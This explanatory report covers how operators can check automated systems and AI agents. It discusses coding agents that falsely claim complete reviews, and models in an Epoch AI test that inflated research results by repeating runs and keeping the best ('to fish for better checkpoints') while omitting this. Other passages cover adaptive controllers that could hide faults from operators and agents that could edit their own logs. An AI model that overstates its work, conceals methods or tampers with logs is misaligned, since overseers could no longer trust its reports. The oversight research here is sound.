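Many coding tools let an agent hand parts of a task to subagents, which are additional copies of a model that work separately and report back. This adds another layer of reporting, because the main agent may see only what its subagents report. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models. They required the agent to use subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the rest.

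| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that left a file untouched | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among those incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegating to subagents improved the reviews considerably. Many more reviews were complete, so fewer reports were misleading. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was less likely to disclose this. Smyth and colleagues emphasise this result and conclude that subagents increase coverage without improving honesty.

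The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% may not mean that delegation made any agent less honest, because the runs left incomplete with subagents probably differed from those left incomplete without them. If a subagent skips two files out of 50 and doesn't mention it, the main agent may lack the information to disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues note a related problem that Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5: the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. The lower overall rate is a reason for users to choose delegation, but the higher rate among incomplete reviews is a reason not to take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

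### What developers report about their own models

AI companies publish a system card with most major models, describing how they tested the model and what problems they found. Several recent cards cover false reports of success. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in the cards for its Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the model sometimes cheats.

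Anthropic has also studied how its staff's agents behave in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, draws on 886 real sessions and describes six recurring kinds of failure. The model sometimes presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. Outside researchers can rarely study such sessions, so these accounts are valuable even though each company is describing its own product.

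Some of the companies' measurements show large improvements. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives figures from the same card showing that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 wrote misleading reports in 40 of its 100 runs.

These results are compatible because summarising coding work is a different task from reporting how much of a large collection one has read. A model may improve greatly at one without improving as much at the other, so a single honesty score may not apply to all of its reports. Error rates from older sessions, such as those in SWE-chat, may also soon be out of date, given the fall from 65.2% to 4.6%.

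### Research reports that overstate the findings

A research report is harder to check than a claim to have read a file, because its main claims are about what the results mean. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips. Their task was to invent a method for training AI models that would match a recent human invention they had not seen.

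Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for slower training and excluded improvements outside the task's scope, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. But both models' reports implied success.

The models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the luckiest ones. Suppose a useless method's scores vary by chance in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then score about 1.5 points above the average, so a model that reports only that run will appear to have found an improvement. Fable 5's report mentioned its repeated runs only in passing and for some measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

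Both reports also exaggerated how new the methods were, describing them in detail but barely acknowledging the existing work behind them. Newer models had similar problems. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in training, based its method on part of the human invention without mentioning it. Anthropic's own tests found a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

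Owen and Bye note that the reports were not directly untrue. The problem was that the models left out facts a reader needed, namely how many runs there had been and where the ideas had come from. A program that checked each sentence against the log might therefore have found little to flag. The test covered one research problem and a handful of models, so it can't show how common such reports are, but it does show that reviewers may have to repeat much of the analysis before they can rely on such a report.

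### Inaccurate reports and intent

None of the three studies of coding agents establishes that an agent meant to deceive. Smyth and colleagues defined overclaiming so that they would not have to judge intent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an agent that reports passing tests it never ran may well have believed its report.

In the proof-checking task, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof and asked it to decide whether to approve it. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in a corrected form without noting the change. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the text. A model that does this could report a line-by-line check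 it never made without intending to mislead the user.

Epoch AI's test provides stronger evidence that models knew what they were doing. In their written reasoning, both models recognised that repeated runs would falsely raise their scores, and Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye still leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that its monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, but describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

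A user deciding whether to accept a report needs to know how often such reports are wrong, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for predicting what would make reports more accurate. A running list of opened files might solve much of the problem if agents lose track of what they have read, but they might ignore the list if training has taught them to make work look complete.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still wrote misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The training may have helped with impossible tasks without carrying over to tasks that are possible but tedious, where an agent can stop early and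 still produce a plausible report.

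## Confidence displays, explanations and adaptive transparency

Designers often respond to unreliable reports by adding information. A decision aid can display its confidence, explain its advice or list the steps it took, and some experimental systems adjust the display to the operator's behavior. This information still comes from the machine, so it is useful only if it is accurate and helps the operator tell good output from bad.

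### Calibrated confidence

A machine's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the machine is right. Of all the statements given 90% confidence, nine in ten should be true. A single statement can't show whether a machine is calibrated, because 90% confidence allows for some false statements. Someone has to collect many statements, find out from another source which were true, and compare that share with the stated confidence. Suppose the pumping station's controller marked every "fault" report "90% confident", but crews who visited the pump found a fault only 39% of the time. The operator could read the reports for years without noticing the discrepancy from the reports alone.

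Developers can also use cases with known answers to correct a machine's confidence scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues used a language model that classified reviews as positive or negative. Its confidence scores were poorly calibrated, as is common with neural networks, so they adjusted the scores using reviews with known labels.

Researchers need such results to judge an operator's trust as well. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* describes a study that had none. It instead asked users whether their trust matched the system's performance, and those who trusted the system too much would probably say it did.

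### A changing confidence display for pilots

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested a confidence display on 30 flight instructors. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid to help detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, which was 70% according to *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012). The other half saw the aid's current confidence and, according to Price, its confidence on the previous four trials.

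Pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Price reports that the other group made twice as many errors on the main task. An overall figure of 70%, even if perfectly calibrated, doesn't help a pilot decide which three recommendations in ten to reject. The changing display gave pilots a reason to trust the aid more on some approaches than on others.

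The display may also have taken up some of the pilots' attention. Both groups had to watch a panel for equipment failures, and both missed every one. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display added no burden, but Price objects that a task everyone fails can't reveal a difference between the groups.

In Price's own experiment, participants chose prescription drug plans with a decision aid. Several types of confidence display, including one that used facial expressions, had no effect on their trust or performance compared with no display. Price doubts that participants used the confidence information at all, and suggests that its value may depend on the task.

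A confidence display can show even an attentive operator only the problems that the machine can detect. Price's example is a navigation device that bases its confidence on the number of satellites, the strength of their signals and the age of its maps. A prominent display like this could have helped the officers of the Royal Majesty, whose receiver had detected the loss of satellite signals. It would not help if a pressure gauge jammed at a normal reading, because the controller could display high confidence in that reading.

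### How often AI models guess

Language models can show uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess instead. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly on its AA-Omniscience test and calculates the share on which the model gave an answer rather than declining. The firm calls this share the "hallucination rate".

In late 2026, the firm's figures for leading models ran from 4% to 59%.

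The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose one model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest. It gives 118 wrong answers, about 13% of all its answers. A second model answers only 400 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest, giving 66 wrong answers, about 14% of its total. The second model is much better at declining when it doesn't know, but its answers are slightly less likely to be right. To decide how far to trust an answer, a user would need to know both the model's guessing rate and the share of questions it answers correctly.

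### Explanations and wrong advice

An explanation should help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but it can also make all advice more persuasive. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues asked 150 online workers to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative. All the workers saw an AI model's answer and its confidence. A third also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the answer, and another third saw highlights on words supporting each of the two possible answers.

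Neither kind of highlighting significantly changed overall accuracy. Highlighting the evidence for the AI's answer slightly improved people's performance when the answer was right and worsened it when the answer was wrong. The effect was weaker when people also saw evidence for the other answer. Bansal and colleagues found similar results in a larger study with about 100 people per condition. In that study, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did better than people alone or the AI alone.

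An average can hide these opposite effects. Suppose an aid is right in 84 of 100 cases. If an explanation raises people's acceptance of right answers from 90% to 93%, they gain about 2.5 correct decisions. If it also raises their acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 65%, they lose 2.4. Overall accuracy hardly changes, although people now catch only 35% of the aid's errors instead of 50%.

Many earlier studies found that explanations improved accuracy, but the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study that Bansal and colleagues cite, people identified deceptive reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made those people agree with the AI more often would have improved their results, whether or not they understood the explanation.

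#### Making people think first

Designers can also make people think about a problem before they see the machine's advice. Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested this with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others saw the advice only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

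When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, participants who immediately saw its advice followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had to think first. The first group found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases, and the second in 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so even those who had to think first would have done better without the wrong advice.

Across all questions, the two groups with AI help found the right ingredient 56% and 57% of the time. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that the delays and extra steps reduced success when the advice was right, from roughly 72% to 67%. Participants also rated these versions as more complex. The approach therefore suits tasks in which accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

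### Interfaces for reviewing an agent's steps

An AI agent's explanation is often a trace, a step-by-step account of its actions and the reasons for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the traces of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

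The first study used the agent's existing trace, which includes its descriptions of its actions. In one task, participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed the trace when it listed three items as added to a shopping cart, although the cart contained two.

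The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can visit the right website and still copy the wrong price.

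For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
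| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. With the interface that improved their accuracy, they were also more confident about the errors they missed.

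With only 12 participants, the results for accuracy and time are compatible with no effect, and the rise in confidence about wrong answers is only just larger than chance might explain. Participants could also browse the web and redo the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the interfaces.

Green ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. The interface made the agent's account easier to read but no more accurate, because the researchers marked each requirement by hand based on that account. A requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met therefore received a tick.

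Other new tools help users find particular kinds of error. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws an agent's run as a diagram, marks errors in red and lets the user start a new branch with further instructions. In the paper's example, the user opens the red items, learns that the agent finished its research but could not save the results, and gives it permission to write files. This works well for failures that produce an error message, but an agent that guesses the price of a child's ticket produces no such message.

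Adding detail can also make a trace harder to use. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites earlier work in which more detail made an agent's behaviour harder to understand. It also describes a timing tradeoff, in which frequent confirmation requests interrupt the work but a single review at the end lets errors build up. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents. The strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well users corrected them.

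Researchers often test these tools by asking people whether the tools are clear. Five computer scientists, for example, gave feedback on the clarity and usefulness of *TraceView* (2026), a tool for inspecting agents that repair software. Such tests can improve a design, but the third Magentic-UI study shows why they can't replace counting the errors people catch.

### Warnings when reliance looks wrong

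A constant display takes effort to monitor, and people may stop noticing it. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a recent shift towards adaptive trust calibration, in which a system chooses when to display information or changes its behaviour to suit the person.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested a warning that appeared only when people seemed to rely on a machine too much. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could inspect an image themselves or leave the inspection to the drone. An on-screen gauge always showed the drone's reliability, which was 90% in good weather. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and the drone's reliability fell to 50%.

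The warning system inferred trust from people's choices, without asking them about it. It compared the drone's reliability with how likely the person was to succeed by hand. If the person was more likely to be right but chose the drone, the system recorded possible overtrust. It gave a warning if this happened at least twice in three consecutive checkpoints, including the latest one.

Okamura and Yamada tried four types of warning, with these average results for the 116 people who inspected enough checkpoints.

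| Type of warning | Manual inspections in good weather | Manual inspections in the storm | Correct results in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a warning, people did not significantly change how often they used the drone, even though they could see the storm and the falling gauge. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect. People who received it also distinguished damaged from undamaged road significantly better than those without a warning, although the differences in the share of correct results were not statistically significant.

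*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports a second experiment that also warned people who used the drone too little. Seventy people used it in alternating periods of good and bad weather. Among those who started in good weather, the group that received warnings increased its manual inspections from 19% to 50% in the storm and reduced them to 22% afterwards, while the group without warnings stayed between 23% and 28%. People who started in a storm and received no warnings did switch to manual inspection in a second storm, which suggests that some people learn from the weather or the gauge, but slowly.

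These warnings were always well founded because the experimenters set the drone's reliability. Outside the laboratory, the system would have to estimate it. Okamura and Yamada suggest using models of the sensors and algorithms, but a sensor with an undetected fault would make the estimate too high. People may also have treated the warnings as instructions. If so, the experiment shows only that they followed good advice, and they may not have recalibrated their trust.

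### Adjusting the display to estimated trust

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that changes how much a robot reveals. Participants searched 15 buildings for gunmen and chose light or heavy armour for each. Light armour took 3 seconds and heavy armour took 7, but participants wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds if they met gunmen. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot's advice was right 70% of the time.

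The robot had three levels of transparency. At the lowest, it reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended a type of armour. The middle level added a bar showing the danger it had measured, and the highest also added seven thermal images from inside the building. The controller works in a cycle:

1. It starts with estimated probabilities that the person's trust is high rather than low, and that their workload is high rather than low.
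2. It predicts how each level of transparency would change these states, given the robot's recommendation and whether its last one was right.
3. It chooses the level with the best expected result, balancing time lost through poor choices of armour against time spent deciding.
4. It observes whether the person follows the recommendation and how quickly, and updates its estimates using Bayes' rule.

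Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people and tested three versions of the controller on 197 others. Constant high transparency gave the best decisions but the slowest responses. The adaptive versions fell between constant high and constant low transparency on both measures, and designers could shift the balance between decision quality and speed by changing one weight. A display that switched between high and low at random might also fall between them, so the experiment doesn't show how much the trust estimate contributed.

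The controller's "trust" variable also mostly records whether people followed the robot's recommendations. In the fitted model, people with high trust followed a recommendation 98% of the time, and people with low trust rejected it more than 99% of the time. The model therefore can't distinguish people who believe the robot from those who follow it for another reason.

Akash and colleagues designed the controller to save time, which can conflict with calibrating trust. After the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following its advice takes 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average. Heavy armour always takes 7 seconds, so someone with no other information should wear it whatever the robot recommends. In the version that gave equal weight to decisions and speed, the controller always acted to raise trust when the robot recommended heavy armour, even though those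 recommendations were right only 70% of the time. This improved participants' results, because wearing heavy armour unnecessarily added only 4 seconds, but it didn't help calibrate their trust.

### How adaptive systems could steer their operators

The same method could work against the operator if its designers gave it a different goal. In the model Akash and colleagues fitted, high transparency was usually the level most likely to make a trusting person distrustful, because people could see when the robot was wrong. Low transparency was sometimes best for keeping trust high. Rewarding a controller whenever people accepted the robot's advice could therefore lead it to hide the thermal images from those who already trusted the robot.

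An estimate of trust would also help the persuasive controller described earlier, which hid faults to keep a plant running. Suppose half of its operators will run the plant only if the chance of a fault is at most 10%, and the other half will accept up to 20%. If the controller can't tell the groups apart, its best policy is to hide about 26% of faults from everyone, which keeps the risk acceptable to the stricter group. If it can identify the more tolerant operators, it can hide 58% of faults from them. With the costs used earlier, that information about their risk tolerance is enough to reduce those operators' gain over 1,000 shifts from about 389 to zero.

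Some newer methods directly predict how a person will respond to the display. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which compares how likely someone is to rely on a machine with and without a confidence cue to decide when to show the cue. A designer could use such predictions to prevent or encourage overreliance.

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) warn in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* that an outside attacker could also exploit the display, either by removing the information operators use to judge a machine or by making the machine perform worse while its display stays the same. They use a computer model of human memory and decision-making to explore how the timing of such attacks would affect how much operators rely on the machine.

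None of these experiments tested a system that exploited its operators. The warnings in the first drone experiment discouraged people from using the drone, but the second experiment used the same message to discourage manual inspection. If mud covered the drone's camera and the system still estimated its reliability at 88%, people who sensibly checked the road themselves would see a warning that their choice might not be a good idea. Designers could reduce this risk by having separate software issue the warnings, based on inspection results that do not come from the drone.

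## Independent channels of verification

Confidence scores, explanations and warnings usually depend on data from the system the operator is trying to judge. An independent channel gives the operator information that has not passed through that system.

In the pumping station example, one "fault" report from the controller raises the chance of a fault from 2% to 39%. Suppose the owner installs a second monitor with the same error rates, its own gauge and its own line to the operator. If both monitors report a fault and their errors are unrelated, the operator can multiply their likelihood ratios, and the chance rises to 95%. But if the new monitor reads the controller's gauge, and that gauge causes all the errors, the second report leaves the chance at 39%.

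### What independence requires

Two channels are independent if an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. This takes several kinds of separation:

- Each channel needs its own sensor, because two displays fed by one gauge will show the same error.
- Each needs its own computer, so that a crash or a break-in affects only one of them.
- Each needs its own power supply.
- The channels need different software, since two copies of a program contain the same mistakes.
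- Someone or something other than the machine must write the account of the machine's work.
- That account must reach the operator by a path the machine can't alter.

Few systems meet all of these conditions, and industries differ in which ones they emphasise. Chemical plants and refineries follow an international standard, IEC 61511, which treats safety systems as separate from ordinary process control. The control system continuously adjusts pumps and valves, while the safety system acts only in specific circumstances, for example by closing a fuel valve if the pressure passes a limit. The safety system typically has its own pressure sensor, logic unit and valve, and engineers usually design the valve to close if the power fails. The standard discourages the two systems from sharing a sensor, because a sensor that read too low could cause dangerous pressure and keep the safety system from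 detecting it.

Airliners give pilots an independent check on their main displays. US rules require large jets to carry a third artificial horizon that works independently of the two main ones. It must run on a power source independent of the aircraft's electrical generating system and, if that system fails, keep working for at least 30 minutes without any action from the pilots. When the two main displays differ, the third helps pilots decide which is wrong.

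Nuclear inspectors have a harder problem, because their instruments may sit for months in plants run by the people under inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts its cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and the cameras add a digital signature to each image. The signature is a code computed from the image and a secret key, so inspectors can detect an altered image even if it travelled over the plant's network. However, a camera would also sign an image of a photograph held in front of its lens, so inspectors still need to visit.

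### Failures with a shared cause

Channels that look separate may still fail together. Let *p* be the chance that a channel has failed when the operator needs it, and let *b* be the share of those failures that come from causes affecting both channels. The chance that both have failed is then approximately

P(both fail) ≈ *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

The term *bp* covers shared causes, and the squared term covers unrelated failures that happen to coincide. With *p* at 1% and *b* at 10%, the probability that both channels fail is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.108%. Independent channels would both fail 0.01% of the time, so the shared causes make a double failure about eleven times as likely.

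| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that two channels both fail | Chance that three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 50% | 0.503% | 0.500% |

At a share of 10%, a third channel hardly helps. The money would be better spent on making the existing two more different, since cutting the share to 1% would reduce double failures by four fifths. The last column is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that every shared cause disables all three channels.

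exida, a safety consultancy, gives a similar formula for two safety channels when either one can do the job:

average chance of failure = (λ_N × T)² ÷ 3 + (λ_C × T) ÷ 2

Here λ_N is the rate of independent failures, λ_C is the rate of shared failures, and T is the time between tests. Testing twice as often cuts the independent term to a quarter but only halves the shared term.

Shared failures can begin at different times. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, quotes a nuclear-industry definition that also covers faults arising within a short time of each other. For example, a technician might calibrate one gauge on Monday and another on Thursday with the same faulty instrument. By Friday both gauges would be wrong by the same amount, and the operator would be reassured to see them agree.

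### Programs written separately

N-version programming is an attempt to get independent software by having several teams each write a program from the same specification. The system uses whatever output the majority of the programs give. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

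Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once in two of them.

The programmers had not copied from one another, and the shared faults that the researchers examined all involved programs from both universities. The students had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only zero. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming is less reliable than the assumption of independence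 implies, not that it is useless.

Coding agents have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five agent systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

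Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two sound programs grouped with it could always outvote it. Nearly a third of the groups still failed at least once, and those groups failed about 416 tests on average, probably because two of their three programs shared the circle mistake. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex, one of the agent systems, failed any test, so anyone who had known this in advance would have done better to use one of them than to take a vote.

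### Language models that make the same mistakes

People often use one language model to check another, but the two may make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

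Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead both people and models. The reason makes little difference to someone relying on the check. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A second model, which approves any answer that matches its own, gets 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both models would get about 20 questions wrong, and the checker would approve about 7 wrong answers. If both get 80 questions wrong and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the checker will approve 48.

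Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Judges also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models.

Asking many models doesn't remove the problem. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but a vote selects the most common answer whether or not it is correct.

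Results for code are similar. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, so asking a model to be unconventional is a poor substitute for using a different model. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest a program must accept, where an independent check would be most valuable.

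Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked at whether two wrong models gave the same answer, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at whether programs failed the same tests more often than their failure rates would predict. Many of the models in both studies are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Both studies suggest choosing a checker from a different company, but neither supports treating two models' approval as two independent pieces of evidence.

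### Whether a second person helps

A second person brings separate judgment but often looks at the same display. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared individuals with two-person crews on a simulated flight task with an imperfect computer aid. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events the aid did not announce and to follow its wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that automation bias affects teams.

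Two people may fail together because each leaves some of the checking to the other, or because one has already told the other what to expect. If two inspectors each miss 20% of faults, and half of those misses have a shared cause, the earlier formula implies that 11% of faults will get past both, compared with 4% if the inspectors were independent. The second inspector still catches almost half of the faults the first misses, but a manager who assumed independence would expect 80%.

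Some workplaces have two people make the same judgment independently. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second reader finds some cancers that the first missed. Similarly, a second operator could read a local gauge before hearing what the control room's screen shows. Showing a colleague the screen and asking whether it looks right is a much weaker check.

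### Checking readings against physics

Duplicate sensors are expensive, but a physical model can sometimes replace them, an approach engineers call analytical redundancy. Stengel explains in *Intelligent Failure-Tolerant Control* that a computer calculates how the equipment should respond and infers failures from the difference between the expected and actual responses.

Suppose a flow meter shows 50 litres a minute entering a closed tank with a base of two square metres. The water should rise by 25 centimetres in ten minutes, but the level sensor shows a rise of only 10. Either sensor could be wrong, or the tank could be leaking 30 litres a minute. The software's model of the tank could also be wrong, for instance if someone installed a wider tank without updating the model.

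Scarl's *Diagnostic Tolerance for Missing Sensor Data* describes a program that narrows down which component has failed. It considers each component in turn, including the sensors, and works out what the other sensors would read if that component alone had failed. It then rules out any component whose failure would not fit the actual readings. If a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank also indicates a 10-centimetre rise, the level sensor is probably sound, and the operator should check the flow meter, the tank and the model.

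The method needs little special programming. By Scarl's count, engineers would have to write 48 conventional rules to keep diagnosing four identical sensors as some of them failed. A program that reasons from a model needs only four short descriptions, one for each sensor, and ignores any sensor known to be broken.

A model check has two main weaknesses. Designers have to allow for some error in the model, so the check can miss a small fault. The readings may also share a path. If all three tank readings pass through one controller, a faulty or compromised controller could report false figures that agree with one another and with the model.

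### A secret signal in the controls

An attacker can pass a model check by replaying sensor readings from normal operation, because those readings obeyed the laws of physics when they were recorded. Mo and Sinopoli analysed this attack in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009), a year before Stuxnet was discovered. They proved that in some control systems a standard detector soon raises alarms no more often during a replay than during normal operation.

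Physical watermarking helps detect replayed sensor readings by adding a small, secret random signal to the controls. This distinguishes live readings, which contain a trace of the current signal, from a recording, which contains only the trace of an old one.

For example, a separate computer at the pumping station might toss a coin every minute and make the pump run 1% faster or slower. Suppose a 1% change in speed moves the pressure by 0.5 units, while the pressure normally varies from minute to minute with a standard deviation of 2 units. Nobody could see the effect in a single reading, but the computer can find it by averaging:

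1. It notes how far each reading is above or below normal.
2. It reverses the sign of that figure for every minute in which it slowed the pump.
3. It averages the results.

Live readings should give an average near 0.5, and a recording should give one near zero. If the computer raises an alarm whenever the average is below 0.25, then after 100 minutes it will miss about 11% of recordings and raise false alarms on about 11% of live readings. After 400 minutes, both error rates will be below 1%. A gauge jammed at a healthy pressure would also trigger the alarm.

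The signal makes control slightly less steady, increasing the variance of the pressure by about 6% in this example. Doubling the signal would give similar accuracy in about 100 minutes instead of 400, but would increase the variance of the pressure by 25%. Mo and Sinopoli's method uses a full model of the plant to predict each reading and adds up the squared errors, which rise during a replay. It has the same tradeoff, because the loss in control performance grows in proportion to the variance of the signal.

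Watermarking also depends on separation. Stuxnet ran inside the controller, so it could have read a secret signal generated there. A separate computer has to generate the signal and test for it, and that computer must receive its readings by a path on which nobody can see the signal. An attacker who can read the signal and has a good model of the plant could calculate the trace the signal should leave and add it to false readings. Watermarking therefore works well against recordings but not against every kind of forgery.

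### Logs that an AI agent cannot change

An AI agent's execution log is the nearest equivalent to an independent gauge, because the agent doesn't write it. But an agent with access to the whole computer might be able to edit the log afterwards. It is safer to send each entry to another machine, where the agent has no permission to change or delete anything.

Developers can also link the entries to make changes detectable. Each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so altering or removing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. Someone has to keep a copy of the latest code outside the log, because an intruder who controlled the log could recompute every code.

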